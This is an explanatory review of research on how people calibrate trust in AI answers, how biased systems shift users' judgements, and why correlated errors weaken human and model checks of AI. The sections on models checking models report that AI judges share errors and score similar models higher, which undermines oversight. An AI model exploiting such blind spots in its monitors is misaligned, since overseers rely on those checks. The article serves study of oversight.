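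The gain is still hypothetical, since Vafa and colleagues did not build a model with human-like errors and test whether people predicted it better. A developer could also get the same benefit without adding errors, by making sure that a model that solves hard problems also solves easier ones. Users may also get better at predicting models with experience, as Rambachan suggests in MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024). But in an earlier experiment, reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's abilities to go together even after seeing evidence that they didn't.

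### Confidence that users read into an explanation

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and this internal confidence is a useful clue to whether the answer is right. Users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of the clue is lost. Their 301 participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. In the first experiment, the explanations were the ones the models produced by default. The AUC here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one:

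| Model and questions | Internal confidence | Users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Users were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy. The size of that overestimate may differ in ordinary use, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right.

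A second experiment varied the length of the explanation. The long versions typically had 64 to 115 words, the short ones 24 to 34, and the shortest gave only an answer and a level of certainty. People trusted longer explanations more but were no better at spotting wrong answers with them (AUC 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the shortest).

The same experiment varied the wording of the explanations, which began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when the wording expressed more certainty. Steyvers and colleagues also simulated a model whose wording always matches its internal confidence, by keeping only the responses where the two agreed. With these responses, users estimated the models' accuracy more closely and distinguished right from wrong answers better than with the default explanations.

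Here a human way of speaking does make trust more accurate, because the wording reflects how reliable the answer is. Random hedging would sound just as human but wouldn't help users. However, the correction has not yet been tested with users as a working system, and it did not improve participants' own answers. They mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who could look up the answer or ask an expert might benefit more from the warning.

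### How a biased system changes its users

People can also pick up a system's biases over many answers. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but the first 50 participants chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these answers classified 65% of new sets as sad.

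New participants then judged each set, saw another verdict and could change their answer. The verdicts came either from the network or from people who had learned from the first group's answers. Glickman and Sharot also told some participants the wrong source. The table gives the share of "sad" answers that participants gave *before* seeing the verdict:

| Real source of the verdicts | What participants were told | First block | Last block |
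|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | A person | no significant change | |

Both the AI's stronger bias and the label "AI" contributed to the shift. In this task, passing the AI off as human made people trust it less. When its verdict contradicted their answer, they changed the answer 33% of the time if they knew the verdict came from an AI and 17% of the time if they thought it came from a person.

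The network exaggerated the bias because its training data were noisy. The first group's answers were right only 63% of the time, and when labels are only weakly related to the faces, the safest guess is the more common label. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with two more networks. One learned from accurate labels with 3% of them switched, and its bias stayed at 3%. The other learned from random labels, 53% of them "sad", and classified every set as sad. A system that outputs only its most likely answer will choose "sad" every time, even if "sad" is only slightly more likely. A model that reported probabilities, as Centaur does, could have given "sad" a 53% chance.

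Accurate systems had the opposite effect. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, even though they answered each time before seeing its estimate. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by 2 points. Relative to each algorithm's intended effect, the two influences were equally strong, but people believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

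Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed White men. Participants picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

The experiments went through the loop only once, from people to AI to other people. Nobody trained a second network on the newly biased answers, so the snowball effect that Glickman and Sharot describe is an extrapolation. The experiments also don't establish how long the bias people picked up from the AI lasts. In the face task, people's initial bias had disappeared with practice before they interacted with the AI.

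### Biases that a model's wording can trigger

An accurate answer can still mislead if its wording triggers a bias in the reader. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, looked for this effect in 162 people who reported medical training or experience. They answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answers.

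Across 939 answers, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but on average across the models, people changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of cases. One participant had correctly judged that a patient's earwax needed no treatment because his hearing was good. After reading in the analysis that earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss, the participant switched to a wrong answer. Cheng, Chan and colleagues interpret the switch as loss aversion, because the text drew attention to a possible harm.

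The evidence that wording caused the harmful changes is weak. Many of the analyses were wrong, although in 19 cases people switched to a wrong answer after reading an analysis that reached the right one. The study also does not describe a group that answered twice without help. In Glickman and Sharot's face task, people who got a second chance with no adviser still changed 4% of their answers.

Deference to authority was the most common bias the researchers identified, appearing in 59% of the explanations they classified. But the models were right 65% of the time and the participants less than half the time, so deferring was often sensible.

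To isolate the effect of wording, Cheng, Chan and colleagues gave the models a fixed set of medical facts to present. They then had another language model make the decisions, once told to reason by the rules of probability and once told to show biases such as anchoring and loss aversion. With text from Llama 3.1 8B, the biased decider was about 6 percentage points less accurate than the unbiased one. With text from GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was below 1 point. Bad wording was mostly a problem of small models in this test. However, a language model told to act biased may not respond to wording as a doctor does.

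### Why shared errors weaken checking

A second opinion catches an error only when it differs from the first. Suppose a person and a model each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. In another 16%, the model is wrong but the person is right and could catch the mistake. If their errors coincide, both are wrong in 20% of cases and the person never objects to a wrong answer.

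Real pairs fall in between. If both have the error rate e, and φ is the correlation between their errors, then

chance that both are wrong = e² + φ × e × (1 − e)

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, estimated φ on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans by AI agents. It was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Applied to the example, these values give:

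| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Answers they agree on that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 94% |
| 0.41 (person and model) | 11% | 87% |
| 0.60 (two models) | 14% | 84% |
| 1 (errors coincide) | 20% | 80% |

With coinciding errors, agreement adds nothing to the 80% that either had alone. The person may still feel reassured by it.

In the study, majority votes of three people were right on 62.5% of 3,957 items and Sonnet on 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, so somebody who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%. None of the methods for choosing between them came close to 78%. Across 260 combinations of data and settings, even the best rule for each combination scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

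Help from a model also made people's errors more like the model's. When the help offered three possible answers with reasons, people's accuracy on items that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When it split the task into parts and filled most of them in, their accuracy on items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy barely changed, because people did better on the items the models got right. Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational, so the help may not account for the whole drop.

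Asking people to decide before they see the model's answer protects that judgement but may not protect later ones. Glickman and Sharot's participants answered first and still drifted towards the AI over time.

Other studies find that people's and models' errors overlap to varying degrees. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found a positive correlation between human and model errors in forecasting. The researchers tried to reverse it with prompts, such as telling the model to predict and correct human errors or to argue against the human view, but only one of 12 attempts made the correlation negative. Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025) reports that popular models misread statistical results in the same way people do, so a model asked to check a researcher's interpretation may repeat the researcher's mistake.

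There is at least one exception. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), specially trained models and a panel of experts judged 89 pitches for management research. Both were wrong on 20 of the pitches, close to the roughly 19 expected if their errors were independent.

### Models that check other models

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' answers, and agreement among several judges looks like strong evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

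n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

For ten judges this gives 10 / 2.89, so even with a modest correlation the panel is only as informative as about 3.5 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system was significantly better only when they ignored the judges' shared errors.

Switching to a different type of judge does not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which answer in a single step. The language models also made nearly all the errors that one decision model made with high confidence.

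Using one model to check another may become less reliable as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

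People are still useful for checking models because they make different mistakes. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested models and people on recognising AI-generated images. The models' results correlated 0.66 to 0.84 with one another but only 0.26 to 0.34 with people's. Training a model to make human errors would reduce this advantage. Users might better predict which questions the model is likely to get wrong, but they would be least able to correct it on those questions.

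### Do people prefer advisers who share their errors?

Superficial human likeness seems to have a modest effect on trust. PsyPost reports that giving an AI financial adviser a name made people less averse to its advice, though only in hypothetical scenarios. In an experiment described by Lab Manager, people identified targets with a robot that gave unreliable advice. A human-looking robot was only marginally more persuasive than a box-like one, which still led people to change their minds about two-thirds of the time. People's accuracy fell from about 70% to 50%.

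The best test of shared errors is *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022), which had 901 participants. They guessed whether someone in a photo was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted a second date, then saw a machine's advice and could revise their guess. Some machines were wrong only on the cases people find hardest, and others only on the cases people find easiest. The machines in each comparison were equally accurate.

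People rated the machines with human-like errors as more useful, more predictable and, wrongly, more accurate. They were also more likely to accept advice from these machines when it contradicted their own guess.

Accepting that advice more readily can be reasonable, though. Suppose a person is right in 70 of 100 yes/no cases and a machine in 84. The machine must then be right in 14 more of their disagreements than the person is. A machine with similar errors disagrees less often, so those 14 make up a larger share (the numbers of disagreements are invented):

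| | Similar errors | Different errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 20 | 40 |
| Machine is right | 17 (85%) | 27 (68%) |
| Person's score if they always follow the machine | 84 | 84 |
| Person's score if they follow it only when it is right | 87 | 97 |

A machine whose errors differ from a person's can improve that person's accuracy more, but only if the person can tell when to follow it. Participants in a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues mostly could not tell. In an exploratory analysis, the machines with different errors raised accuracy only slightly more than the others did, and fell much further short of the possible improvement.

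Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa (2025), in *Effective but untrustworthy*, tested what happens when an AI shares people's general bias rather than their mistakes on particular cases. In a task framed as identifying diseased cells, more than 500 people in Japan judged whether dark tiles covered more than half of an image. Most of them tended to overestimate the dark area. On the difficult images, they were right 76% of the time with an accurate AI and 74% with one that moderately underestimated. With an AI that shared their tendency to overestimate, they were right 62% of the time, or 51% if its bias was extreme. Yet people tended to find an AI more trustworthy when its bias matched their own.

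The two experiments give some support to the idea that people prefer advisers with familiar errors, but they used simple visual and yes/no tasks with artificial advisers. Neither tested a language model or a bias such as loss aversion. Dolan (2026) reports that people found human nurses more credible than AI on health advice, but that whether the advice matched their own intuitions often mattered more than its source. If this also holds for chatbots, a company that picks the version its users trust most could end up with the one least likely to correct them.
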